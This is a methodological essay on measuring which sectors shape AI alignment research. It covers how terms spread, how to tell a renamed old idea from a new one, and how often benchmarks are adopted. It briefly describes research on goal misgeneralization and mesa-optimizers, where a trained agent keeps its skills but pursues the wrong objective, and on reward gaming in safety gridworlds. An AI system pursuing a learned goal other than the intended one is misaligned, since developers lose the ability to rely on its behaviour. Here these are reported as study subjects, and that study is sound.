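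Computer science abstracts in the top quarter for use of new language had about twice as many expected citations as those in the bottom quarter, after adjustments for age, length, number of authors and content. For legal opinions, the ratio was 1.6. Soni and colleagues don't conclude that new language causes citations. A useful method may attract citations while its name spreads.

The method suits "alignment" better than a keyword search because it can separate the AI sense from the older ones without a list of rules. But it handles only single words, so it can't score "value alignment" as a phrase. It also finds early users, who may not be originators. One of the leading documents for the new sense of "android" is a 2010 paper about Google's operating system, but the name came from the product. So a sector could score very well by writing early papers about another sector's work.

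*The Development and Migration of Concepts from Donor to Borrower Disciplines* (Losee, 1995) traced terms from one discipline to another by comparing when their use grew fastest in each. Losee counted the titles and abstracts that contained each of about 30 terms in databases of mathematics, economics, psychology, education and sociology. He did this for two-year periods from 1974 and divided each count by the number of documents in the database. He called the discipline with the earliest strong growth peak the donor and those that peaked later the borrowers. Growth in the use of "chaos" peaked in mathematics around 1980 and in education about ten years later. Growth in the use of "nonlinear" peaked in economics about four years after it did in mathematics.

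Losee's method avoids an arbitrary threshold, but the growth peak depends on speed as well as on starting date. He modelled the growth of a term as

$$R = \frac{c}{p_m}\, p_t\,(p_m - p_t),$$

where $p_m$ is the number of potential users, $p_t$ is the number who have used the term by time $t$, and $c$ sets the speed. Growth is fastest when half the potential users have adopted the term. If 1% of a sector's researchers use it at the start, the peak comes after $\log(99)/c$ years. With $c = 0.6$, the value Losee used as an illustration, that is 7.7 years. With $c = 1.2$, it is 3.8 years. Two sectors that took up a term in the same year could therefore peak almost four years apart, simply because news travels faster in one of them. A frontier lab where everyone reads the same internal channels might well be faster than several hundred university departments.

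A term's true source can also be missing from the data. Physicists did much of the early work on chaos, but Losee had no physics database, so mathematics could appear as the donor even if both mathematics and education had borrowed from physics. Alignment studies that leave out forum posts could misidentify a term's source in the same way. Losee acknowledged that the timing couldn't establish a causal link and proposed checking the citations in the borrowing field's early papers.

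### A two-year lag in machine learning

*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reports the best-known result of this kind for AI. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at the leading conferences NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR. They classed a paper as academic if its affiliations included a term such as "University" and no company from their list, and as industry if its affiliations included a listed company and no academic term. They put papers with both in a separate mixed group.

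Hagendorff and Meding compared how often academic and industry papers contained "adversarial" or "reinforcement". The first word covers two popular subjects, generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, and attacks that fool a model with altered inputs. The second refers to reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Industry papers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to contain the terms, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 17.7. Hagendorff and Meding concluded from the curves for NeurIPS and ICML that academia was roughly two years behind industry.

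The gap between the two sectors' shares is fairly solid, but the two-year lag is much less so, because only the gap was tested and the lag was read from a graph. If two shares rise by $r$ points a year and stay $g$ points apart, the lower one will look as if it is $g/r$ years behind. A gap of 11.5 points and a rise of about 6 points a year therefore produce an apparent lag of about two years, even if neither sector influences the other. Companies may simply have done more reinforcement learning throughout because they had more computing power, and five years of data can't easily distinguish that from an earlier start.

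The search also covered each paper's full text, including the bibliography, so a paper could count as "adversarial" just because it cited another with that word in the title. The list of companies omitted OpenAI, so a paper by OpenAI alone counted in neither sector, and one that OpenAI wrote with a university counted as academic. Since OpenAI worked heavily on reinforcement learning in those years, adding it to the list would probably widen the industry lead.

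Hagendorff and Meding point out a more serious confound in their citation results. Companies hire successful academics, so industry papers may be cited more because of who wrote them, not where the writers work. Hiring also makes it harder to trace how a term spreads. Ian Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal when he and his colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014, and he later joined Google. When a researcher makes such a move, the term appears in industry papers even though no one new has adopted it. An analyst can estimate this effect by tracking individual authors and separately counting those who used the term in an earlier job.

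The study also doesn't give a lag for safety research. Hagendorff and Meding counted "AI safety" together with eight other social-impact terms, including "privacy" and "security", and the two sectors used those terms at nearly the same rate.

### What a name can decide

Terms are worth tracing despite these difficulties because a name can affect what researchers treat as the problem. Yudkowsky preferred "alignment" to "control problem" because the latter suggested to him people wrestling with a machine already heading in a bad direction. He also thought "AI safety" made the work sound separate from building AI. Engineers have no special theory of "bridge safety", he argued, because a bridge that stays up is what they are trying to build. Researchers who accept this framing will look for ways to build the right goals into a system from the start, while those who think in terms of control may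 put more effort into restricting a system whose goals they don't trust.

A term can also be defined too broadly to guide anyone. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's definition of "alignment" covers almost any work that helps AI produce good outcomes, including some that only makes AI more capable. If people define the word so differently, two sectors can use it while working on different problems.

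Comparing MIRI's 2014 agenda with AAAI's call for 2026 suggests that AAAI adopted the word "alignment" and the general aim of matching AI systems to human values, but few of the research problems that MIRI attached to them. MIRI's agenda came with six supporting papers, on corrigibility (building systems that accept correction), decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about self-improving agents, realistic world-models and value learning. Among the eight topics in AAAI's call, value alignment is close to value learning, and oversight and control overlap with corrigibility. MIRI's other four subjects don't appear, while the call includes interpretability, governance, evaluation and public participation. Counting every use of "AI alignment" as a success for MIRI's agenda would therefore greatly exaggerate its influence on what people study.

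Some names spread mainly because they are catchy or convenient. When LessWrong users discussed Russell's essay in November 2014, one suggested that MIRI could attract companies by talking about "value alignment" or "goal alignment" instead of the fate of humanity. The commenter called this a branding suggestion and thought that much of MIRI's research could stay the same. A term that spreads for this reason may set the agenda by bringing in new researchers, or it may only give existing work a better label for grant applications. An analyst can distinguish the two by comparing what adopters worked on before and after they started using the term.

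A study that starts from the terms people use today has survivorship bias, because it leaves out most of the terms that failed. Terms that competed with "AI alignment" included "Friendly AI" and "robust and beneficial AI", and Stuart Russell later preferred "provably beneficial AI" and "the control problem". Suppose nonprofits coined 40 terms, of which four caught on, and labs coined five, of which three caught on. Counting only the terms that caught on would put nonprofits ahead by four to three, even though a lab's term was six times as likely to catch on. To avoid this bias, a study can list the terms in documents from an early year, without using knowledge of which ones lasted, and then track every term on the list.

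## Telling a new idea from a new name for an old one

Tracing a term shows how far the name has spread, but the term may be a new name for a much older idea or line of work. An analyst who overlooks this relabelling will credit whoever coined the term with starting research that others were already doing.

Psychologists call the confusion a jangle fallacy when one thing has two names and a jingle fallacy when two things share a name. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* argues that both make psychological studies hard to compare. Alignment research has both problems, sometimes with the same term.

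### A test for relabelling

The analyst first defines the idea without using its name, as a list of conditions that a reader could check against a paper from any decade. For "handover loss", the conditions might be that one agent passes a job to another and some of the user's limits get lost. Studies of hospital shift changes may already describe this problem, but they count only if "agent" can mean a person as well as an AI system. Almost any idea looks old under a loose definition and new under a very tight one, so the analyst should fix the conditions before searching.

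The next step is to search older literatures, which will probably use other words. In "self-consistency", for example, a language model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) treats this as a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that picks the output with the lowest expected error. A search for "self-consistency" would probably miss the earlier work on that method.

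People in neighbouring fields often know the precedents, so their complaints that something is "not new" are a good place to start. A language model can also compare a new term's definition, with the name removed, with thousands of old abstracts, and people can then read the closest matches. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes a similar method for psychology. *Mechanist* (2026) sorts papers about the inner workings of AI models by object of study, setting and method, because researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different terms.

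The analyst then records two dates. The earliest document that meets every condition dates the idea, and the first use dates the name. It also helps to note any evidence that the people who introduced the name knew the earlier work, such as a citation or a shared co-author. The case then falls into one of four classes:

| Class | What the search finds |
|---|---|
| New idea | No earlier document meets the definition |
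| Old idea renamed | An earlier document meets it, and the people who introduced or adopted the name knew that work |
| Parallel discovery | Another document meets it, but the people who introduced the name apparently didn't know that work |
| Old name with a new sense | An earlier document uses the name but doesn't meet the definition |

Authors sometimes know about work that they don't cite, so a verdict of parallel discovery is always provisional.

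### Dating "mechanistic interpretability"

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, then at OpenAI. The term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic, where they used the term heavily. In 2021 they published its first explicit definition, which compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

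The phrase itself may be older. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science for the phrase together with "machine learning" and found isolated papers from as early as 2010. They warn that such searches also return work on mechanisms in medicine and other sciences, so the early papers probably use the phrase in another sense. Unless someone reads those papers and finds otherwise, 2020–21 is the best date for the name.

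To work out when the idea began, an analyst needs to define it, for example as "identifying parts of a trained network that cause some of its behaviour, and testing this by changing those parts". Researchers in natural language processing were already doing this. Saphra and Wiegreffe list studies of the linguistic structure inside neural networks from 2016, a dedicated workshop from 2018 and, by 2019, experiments that intervened on a model's internals. The idea is therefore at least a year older than the name for language models. In computer vision, where Olah's group began, Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new.

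The two groups had little contact. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by arguments that language models could threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community was growing.

Citation habits may have helped keep them apart. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that papers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision cited their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if authors chose references at random. NLP and vision were the most isolated from each other. The figures cover whole fields, so they are only indirect evidence about interpretability.

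The test therefore gives three results for one term. In computer vision in 2020, the term named a new idea. When Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, it probably named a parallel discovery. When NLP researchers later began calling their existing work "mechanistic", they were renaming an old idea. This history comes from one side of the dispute, since Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in the older NLP community. However, they discussed it with Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability.

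An analyst can also measure whether a name still divides two groups. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) set out to do this for research on drawing insights from tables. It gave each of 181 works the task label that the work's authors used, then tested whether the 999 citations among them tended to join works with the same label. One standard measure is

$$r = \frac{w - e}{1 - e},$$

where $w$ is the share of citations that stay within a label and $e$ is the share that would do so by chance. Suppose 80% of the citations among papers on the same problem stay within a label, when chance would give 50%. Then $r = 0.6$, while a value of zero would mean that the label made no difference. Authors also tend to cite recent papers from their own subfield, so the analyst should compare papers of similar age and subject.

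### Four meanings and four counts

Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- The narrow technical meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- The broad technical meaning is any research that describes a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural meaning is any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- The broad cultural meaning is any interpretability research, especially on language models.

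Whether an analyst treats a term as a new idea or as a new name for an old one can change which sector leads. As an invented example, suppose an analyst has a corpus of 400 interpretability papers and posts, each from a single sector.

| Type of work | Universities | Frontier labs | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal study of internals, from the mechanistic community | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Causal study of internals, from others | 50 | 8 | 2 |
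| Other study of internals, from the mechanistic community | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| Other study of internals, from others | 102 | 13 | 5 |
| Study of inputs and outputs only, from others | 70 | 15 | 5 |

Each meaning includes different rows:

| Meaning | Documents that count | Universities | Frontier labs | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | 120 | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Broad technical | 310 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
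| Narrow cultural | 130 | 19% | 50% | 31% |
| Broad cultural | 400 | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Frontier labs lead only under the narrow cultural meaning, and that result is partly circular. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic community by its lead authors' networks and how those authors entered the field. If the community formed around the work of one or two labs, counting the community's papers will tend to favour labs. Analysts comparing sectors should therefore use a technical meaning and report which one they used.

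Published counts differ just as widely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search of the Web of Science for the phrase returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), which reviews only research on how language models handle syntax, classed 140 papers as mechanistic. The review is more recent, but much of the gap probably comes from what Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call "exclusion", which happens when researchers do relevant work without using the term or publish it on blogs that the database doesn't cover.

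Some of the review's 140 papers would not meet the narrow technical definition. Their most common methods were probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect information in a model's activations, and behavioural tests. Neither method alone shows what causes the model's output. The review labelled each paper by whether it observed a model, intervened on it or did both, so an analyst could use those labels to apply the narrow definition.

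Some researchers want to narrow the meaning further, to a complete causal path from a model's input to its output. This would exclude most early work in the field, including the discovery of induction heads. These parts of a language model help it continue a repeated pattern, such as adding B after ABABA, but they are only one step on the path.

### When a later paper gets the credit

Retroactive credit is credit that people assign after an idea has become known, either by naming someone as its source or by placing older work under a newer label. It can easily go to the work that made the idea popular.

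Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a model produce an answer. Researchers first run the model on a normal input and save its internal activations. Then they run it on a corrupted input that makes it answer incorrectly. They run the corrupted input again, but replace some of the activations with the saved ones. If the model then answers correctly, the parts they restored probably helped to produce the answer.

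In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from the same year about ROME, a technique for editing what a language model has learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied the method to neural networks in 2020. A search for "activation patching" could easily miss earlier work, because researchers also call the method "interchange intervention". Choosing a source by counting citations can repeat the mistake, since newcomers are likely to cite whatever paper their guide recommends.

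The guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but put ROME in a different category, although ROME uses activation patching. An analyst who adopted the guide's categories and attributions would trace a mechanistic interpretability method to a paper outside the mechanistic interpretability corpus.

The idea behind sparse autoencoders is harder to date. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, ideally with one meaning each, and represents each pattern of activations as a combination of a few of them. Anthropic published promising results with the method in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-up works from 2024. They also list seven works on sparse coding from the NLP community, the earliest from 2018.

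*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique back to 1996 research on sparse coding. The right date depends on the definition. If the technique is representing data as a combination of a few learned features, it dates from 1996 or earlier. If the data have to be representations of language, it dates from 2018 or earlier. If the definition requires a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a large language model, 2023 may be right.

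Anthropic therefore didn't originate sparse coding, but it probably set an agenda. The older papers had been available for years, but the rush to apply sparse coding to large language models came only after Anthropic's results.

### A history that reaches back to 1986

Researchers can also apply a new name to work that predates it. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues suggest that much work from before the term "mechanistic interpretability" (MI) "can also be considered part of MI's history". Their examples include Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks can learn to spread a concept across several units, and a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman tracked how a network's internal state changed as it processed a sentence word by word.

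The survey shows that this research predates the term, a useful correction for newcomers whose reading lists begin in 2021. But an analyst who used it to decide what counts as mechanistic interpretability would move the field's origin back 34 years, from a series of OpenAI posts to university research. Saphra co-wrote the survey, so it isn't an independent check on the 2024 history either.

Older work can resemble a new field without having influenced it. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as building directly on sparse coding, a claim about descent that an analyst can check in reference lists and acknowledgements. They claim only a likeness when they write that recent research on circuits in language models "resonate[s]" with work from 1992 on extracting simple step-by-step machines from neural networks. An older paper helped set the modern agenda only if it reached today's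 researchers, directly or through others.

The analyst can keep retroactive credit out of the count by recording how authors described their work at publication and putting any later label in a separate column.

### Did "goal misgeneralization" rename "inner alignment"?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered what happens when a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches for ways to achieve some objective. They called this mesa-optimization. Inner alignment is the problem of making the model's own objective match the one its developers used in training.

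Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later demonstrated a related failure. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

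In the workshop version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey describe an agent that keeps its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions "yet pursues the wrong objective". They first called this an "objective robustness failure", a term Hubinger had used in 2020, and changed it to "goal misgeneralization" at the suggestion of Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Only the name changed. The later abstract has almost the same sentence, with "goal" in place of "objective".

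The change makes the new name hard to date. arXiv lists the paper under its current title with an original date of May 2021, but a message to Oregon State University's Alignment Reading Group uses the earlier title. An analyst who relied on the arXiv listing would date the new name more than a year too early.

Correct publication dates would also mislead. Langosco and colleagues presented their conference paper in July 2022, three months before Shah, Varma and colleagues released *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The earlier paper therefore came from a mainly university team that had borrowed the name from Shah, who was at a lab. A footnote and the acknowledgements credit Shah, but a search for the first use of the name would miss this.

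Whether the new name also replaced "inner alignment" depends on the definitions. Hubinger and colleagues required a learned optimizer with its own objective. Langosco and colleagues required low reward in a changed environment, together with behaviour $\tau$ that fits a goal-directed agent better than an unoptimised process:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system. They also required that the system still be able to do the intended task in the new setting. In one example, they gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which the model asked the user for each of the two unknown numbers in a sum before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering.

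| Case | Misaligned mesa-optimizer (2019) | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Not shown, because nobody demonstrated an internal search | Yes | Yes |
| Gopher asks "What's 6?" | Not shown | No, because it isn't reinforcement learning | Yes |
| A learned optimizer with the wrong objective misbehaves in familiar conditions | Yes | No | No |

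The newer definitions changed the idea by dropping the internal optimizer and requiring the failure to appear in new conditions, but the core of the idea was older. Langosco and colleagues credit two 2019 works, including the one by Hubinger and colleagues, with perhaps the first explicit distinction between an agent that loses its abilities in new conditions and one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. The best entry is probably "old idea renamed, with a wider definition", with separate dates for the idea (2019), the first experiments (2021) and the name (2022). Universities then get most of the credit for the experiments, and a frontier lab gets the credit for the name.

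Researchers who study mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization disagree about how much the two concepts overlap. Shah and colleagues call mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization, but elsewhere in the same paper they equate goal misgeneralization with inner misalignment. Langosco and colleagues treat mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization as distinct, but allow that a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization could remove the difference.

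Later writers are no more consistent. *AI Deception* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as the form the inner alignment problem takes, while *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats mesa-optimization separately, as the inner-alignment route to a bad goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains the coin experiment as "goal misgeneralisation", with the British spelling, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses "inner alignment". Counting only the newer name would miss some of the work on this problem, and merging the two names would hide the change in definition.

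### Measuring relabelling

Dates for an idea and its name don't show how much of a term's spread comes from people renaming their own work. An analyst can estimate this from the publication records of the people who use the term. If $U$ is the set of authors who have used it, and $V$ is the subset who had already published on the same matter without it, the relabelling share is

$$R = \frac{|V|}{|U|}.$$

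"The same matter" means work that meets the nameless definition. Langosco and Sharkey would belong to $V$ for "goal misgeneralization" because they had already published the same finding under another name.

Here is an invented example with 200 users of a term, sorted by employer at the time they first used it:

| Sector | Users | Had published on the same matter | Had published only on other subjects | No earlier publications | Relabelling share |
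|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 110 | 58 | 27 | 25 | 53% |
| Frontier labs | 50 | 9 | 31 | 10 | 18% |
| Nonprofits | 40 | 3 | 22 | 15 | 8% |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 35% |

More people changed subject at labs (31) than at universities (27), even though universities had the most users of the term. More than half the university users were already doing the work, so a simple count of users would overstate the term's influence there. The 50 authors with no earlier publications are harder to interpret, because the record doesn't show what they would otherwise have studied.

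The share should also be calculated for each year. If Saphra and Wiegreffe's history is right, the share for "mechanistic interpretability" should be low in 2021, when most users were newcomers, and rise after 2023, as NLP researchers adopted the term. In the invented example, 6 of the first 60 users (10%) might have already published on the subject, compared with 64 of the next 140 (46%).

The measure has the same weakness as the test, since a broader definition puts more people in $V$. Under the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic interpretability", anyone who had probed a model's activations would count as relabelling. Missing forum posts shrink $V$ by making some experienced researchers look like newcomers. Someone in $V$ may have changed direction within the subject, for example from probing to circuits, so the analyst should read a sample of papers from before and after each author's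 first use of the term.

### When a new name does set an agenda

Defenders of a new name for old work could argue that the name still sets an agenda by bringing people and money to that work. This argument holds for any newcomers who would otherwise have worked on something else.

Saphra and Wiegreffe supply much of the evidence for this reply. They attribute the field's new popularity to the mechanistic community. They also note that charities connected with effective altruism have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and that the community's work on circuits has inspired NLP researchers. Students and funders had reasons to prefer the new label.

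A name can also attract funding without changing anyone's research. In 2003, Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology", complained that people were applying it to work that scientists had done for decades. *nano a gigantic label* (2003) reported that the US Congress had recently earmarked $2.4 billion for nanotechnology. A laboratory that used its share to continue the same experiments gained funding from the name but kept its existing agenda. The name did help to change research if a laboratory used the money to hire chemists who would otherwise have worked on something else.

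A new name can also waste newcomers' time by leading them to repeat earlier work. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, and NLP researchers have complained that people who learned the field this way keep reinventing older tools. Even so, the name has influenced what these people work on.

The reply is weakest on what brought the newcomers in. Mechanistic interpretability grew while language models were improving quickly and attracting researchers from many fields, so some of its newcomers might have studied these models' internals under any name. An analyst could help separate the two explanations by using grant records to compare applicants who narrowly won funding for mechanistic interpretability with those who narrowly missed it. If only the winners moved into the subject, the grants changed what people studied,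 and the funder deserves part of the credit for setting the agenda.

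## Measuring whose benchmarks the field adopts

Researchers can give their work a new name without changing anything else about it, and they can cite a benchmark in one line. To use somebody else's benchmark, they have to obtain the data, run a model on it, score the answers and publish a number that may make their method look bad. If researchers use a benchmark, that is therefore better evidence that its makers affected their work than if they only cite it.

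Using a benchmark is better evidence of adoption than citing it, but how much better depends on the effort involved. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks, so a single pass took more than 21,000 answers. They also reworded the items, embedded them in simulated deployments and compared automatic grades with human ones. By contrast, someone who already uses a testing package such as EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness can often add a benchmark by typing its name, and a use that takes so little effort is only slightly better evidence than a citation.

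### How a benchmark defines progress

A benchmark turns a vague aim into a task and a score. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an early example, was a set of small grid-based games covering eight safety problems, including side effects and reward gaming. Agents learned from a visible reward, but researchers judged them by a performance score hidden from them. Two leading learning methods of the time failed to solve the games satisfactorily. Anyone who used the games accepted DeepMind's list of problems and its definition of solving them. The games are now mostly of historical interest because labs now test language models instead.

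The choice of what to score can favour one solution over another. A model that refuses everything gets top marks on a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests, but scores badly on XSTest, a dataset that checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Developers have to balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones if they report both scores, but not if they report only the first.

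As Koch, Denton and colleagues explain in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), government funders brought benchmarking to machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s to find out what their grants were achieving. Good results on established benchmarks now help researchers publish and build a reputation. A researcher may therefore use a benchmark because reviewers expect it, even if they think it measures the wrong thing. The benchmark has still affected their work, but reviewers and funders share responsibility for that effect with the benchmark's makers.

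### Counting uses and measuring concentration

The procedure has five steps:

1. List every benchmark on the topic, including those that nobody else has used.
2. Assign each benchmark's makers to sectors, using the same rules as for papers.
3. Search the corpus for actual uses. A use is a new result that the authors report on the benchmark. A mention in the introduction doesn't count, and neither does a score copied from another paper.
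4. Set aside uses by the makers and their colleagues.
5. Compute each sector's share of the benchmarks and its share of the uses.

Let $n$ be the number of benchmarks, $x_b$ the number of uses of benchmark $b$, and $w_{bs}$ the fraction of the credit for $b$ that goes to sector $s$. The creation share and adoption share are

$$C_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b w_{bs}, \qquad A_s = \frac{\sum_b w_{bs}\,x_b}{\sum_b x_b}.$$

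If a sector's adoption share is higher than its creation share, other people use its benchmarks more than the average benchmark.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to study inequality, measures how unevenly the uses fall. It is 0 if every benchmark has the same number of uses and approaches 1 if a single benchmark has them all. With $\bar{x}$ as the mean number of uses,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

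This formula gives low values for small samples, so Koch and colleagues multiply the result by $n/(n-1)$. In the invented "handover loss" case, the lab's benchmark had 63 of the 70 recorded uses. Suppose two other benchmarks had 5 and 2. The differences between the three counts are 58, 61 and 3, and each appears twice in the double sum, for a total of 244. The denominator is 420, so $G = 0.58$, or 0.87 after the correction.

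The coefficient of 0.87 shows that the adoption share depends on very few benchmarks, so one mistake in assigning a sector could reverse the result. It doesn't show who leads, because it would be the same if a university had made the popular benchmark.

### Twelve institutions and half of all uses

Koch and colleagues made the best-known count of this kind, which covers machine learning as a whole. In June 2021 they downloaded the records of Papers With Code, a site that listed papers with the datasets they used. They kept only datasets that someone other than the makers had used, and credited each of 43,140 uses to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced the dataset.

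Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of dataset uses, and the Gini coefficient across institutions had risen to more than 0.80. Concentration also increased within individual research tasks, such as face recognition, and the median Gini coefficient for a task reached 0.60 in 2020. These results don't show whether companies or universities lead. Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarks give a few powerful institutions a way to shape the field's agenda, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their paper.

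The last-author rule is a reasonable guide to who ran a project. But it gives one institution all the credit for a joint dataset, which would be a serious problem in alignment, where companies and universities often build datasets together.

The records also didn't reliably separate papers that used a dataset from papers that only mentioned it. Volunteers added datasets and tasks to Papers With Code, and software then searched arXiv for more papers that used them. A paper could qualify by repeating a dataset's name several times. Koch and colleagues removed cases where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. This would exclude a translation paper that mentions a face-recognition dataset, but not a face-recognition paper that criticises the dataset without using it.

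Even when researchers actually use a benchmark, their use may have little to do with its makers' agenda. Only about 7% of the image-generation papers tested their models on datasets developed for image generation, and the rest borrowed datasets from other tasks. An analyst should therefore record why researchers used a benchmark as well as how often.

The study cannot easily be extended to 2026 because two of its data sources have closed. At the end of 2021, Microsoft closed the database that supplied the authors' institutions. Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025. Saved copies of the site's records remain available, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched a page of trending papers as a partial successor.

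*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a newer source that combines about 102,000 recorded results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Counting every result would overstate adoption, because a leaderboard that runs one benchmark on 500 models produces 500 results from a single decision to adopt it. Counting each pair of evaluator and benchmark once avoids this problem.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as one benchmark. Reuel and colleagues group variants into families, so MATH-500, for example, belongs to the MATH family. Counting by family credits the original makers with every variant, while counting variants separately credits whoever adapted them. Analysts should count both ways if the original and its variants come from different sectors.

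### Who makes safety datasets and whose get used

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) is the best worked example for AI safety. It reviews 144 public text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, all published between June 2018 and December 2024. The researchers started with 44 datasets they knew about, added 51 that other people suggested and found 49 more by following references.

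Teams made up entirely of academics and nonprofit staff produced 69 of the datasets (48%). Mixed teams of academics and industry researchers produced 45 (31%), and industry teams produced 30 (21%). The review groups universities with nonprofits, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two leads. The difference could matter, since Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, had the most datasets, with 15 each. The industry category also includes companies that aren't frontier labs.

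Röttger and colleagues then looked at what developers reported when they released their models. They took the top 50 entries as of 25 July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. These came from 29 model releases, all by companies. The table shows the five datasets that appeared most often.

| Dataset | What it tests | Makers | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common human falsehoods | University of Oxford and OpenAI | 8 |
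| BBQ | Social bias in answers to questions | New York University | 6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Responses to attempts to provoke harmful output | Anthropic | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text completions | Universities, the Allen Institute for AI and Microsoft | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text completions | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | 3 |

AnthropicRedTeam is the only dataset made by a lab alone, and it accounts for 3 of the 23 uses (13%). Datasets from academic and nonprofit teams account for 9 (39%). Those from mixed teams have the largest share, with 11 (48%), although they make up fewer than a third of the datasets.

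To say whether industry leads, the analyst has to divide the credit for the mixed teams' datasets. The choice matters a great deal:

| Credit for mixed teams' datasets | Industry's creation share | Industry's adoption share |
|---|---|---|
| All to academia and nonprofits | 21% | 13% |
| Half to each side | 36% | 37% |
| All to industry | 52% | 61% |

In the same data, industry's share of benchmark uses can range from an eighth to a clear majority, depending on who gets credit for benchmarks that industry made jointly with another sector. If one sector gets all of that credit, the leading sector's lead is larger when the analyst counts uses than when the analyst counts benchmarks created. If each sector gets half, the two measures give almost the same result.

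The last-author rule gives industry 26% of the uses. It credits TruthfulQA to Oxford and ToxiGen to Microsoft, although people from both industry and academia worked on each. Dividing the credit by author would be fairer, but it requires the author lists of all 45 mixed datasets. If there isn't time for that, it is better to keep mixed teams as a third group than to present any row of the table as the answer.

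Whatever the choice, datasets built by industry alone account for less than half of the uses of public safety datasets in this sample. The 29 releases reported results on 14 such datasets, six of which appeared only once. Outside the top five, the other three must have appeared two or three times each, so there were between 35 and 38 uses in all. Even if industry teams alone built all nine datasets outside the top five, industry-only datasets would account for at most 18 of 38 uses, or 47%.

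The Gini coefficient is much less stable. If the three datasets in the middle appeared twice each, the corrected value for the 14 datasets is 0.42, which suggests only moderate concentration. Adding the 130 datasets that no release used raises it to 0.95. That is a little too high, because some of the 144 datasets came out after July 2024, but the coefficient is still above 0.9 with only the 85 datasets published by the end of 2023. The higher values better reflect that no leading developer reported a result on the typical safety dataset. Koch and colleagues excluded unused datasets, so a comparison with their figures has to exclude them too.

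All the users in this sample were companies, so it shows whose tests companies chose to report but doesn't cover what university researchers used. Röttger and colleagues also examined nine popular benchmark suites, which each combine several tests and together included 26 of the safety datasets. TruthfulQA appeared in four suites, and five other datasets, including BBQ and XSTest, appeared in three each. People who build suites also influence which tests get used, because everyone who runs a suite uses all its parts.

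### Influence that a count of uses can miss

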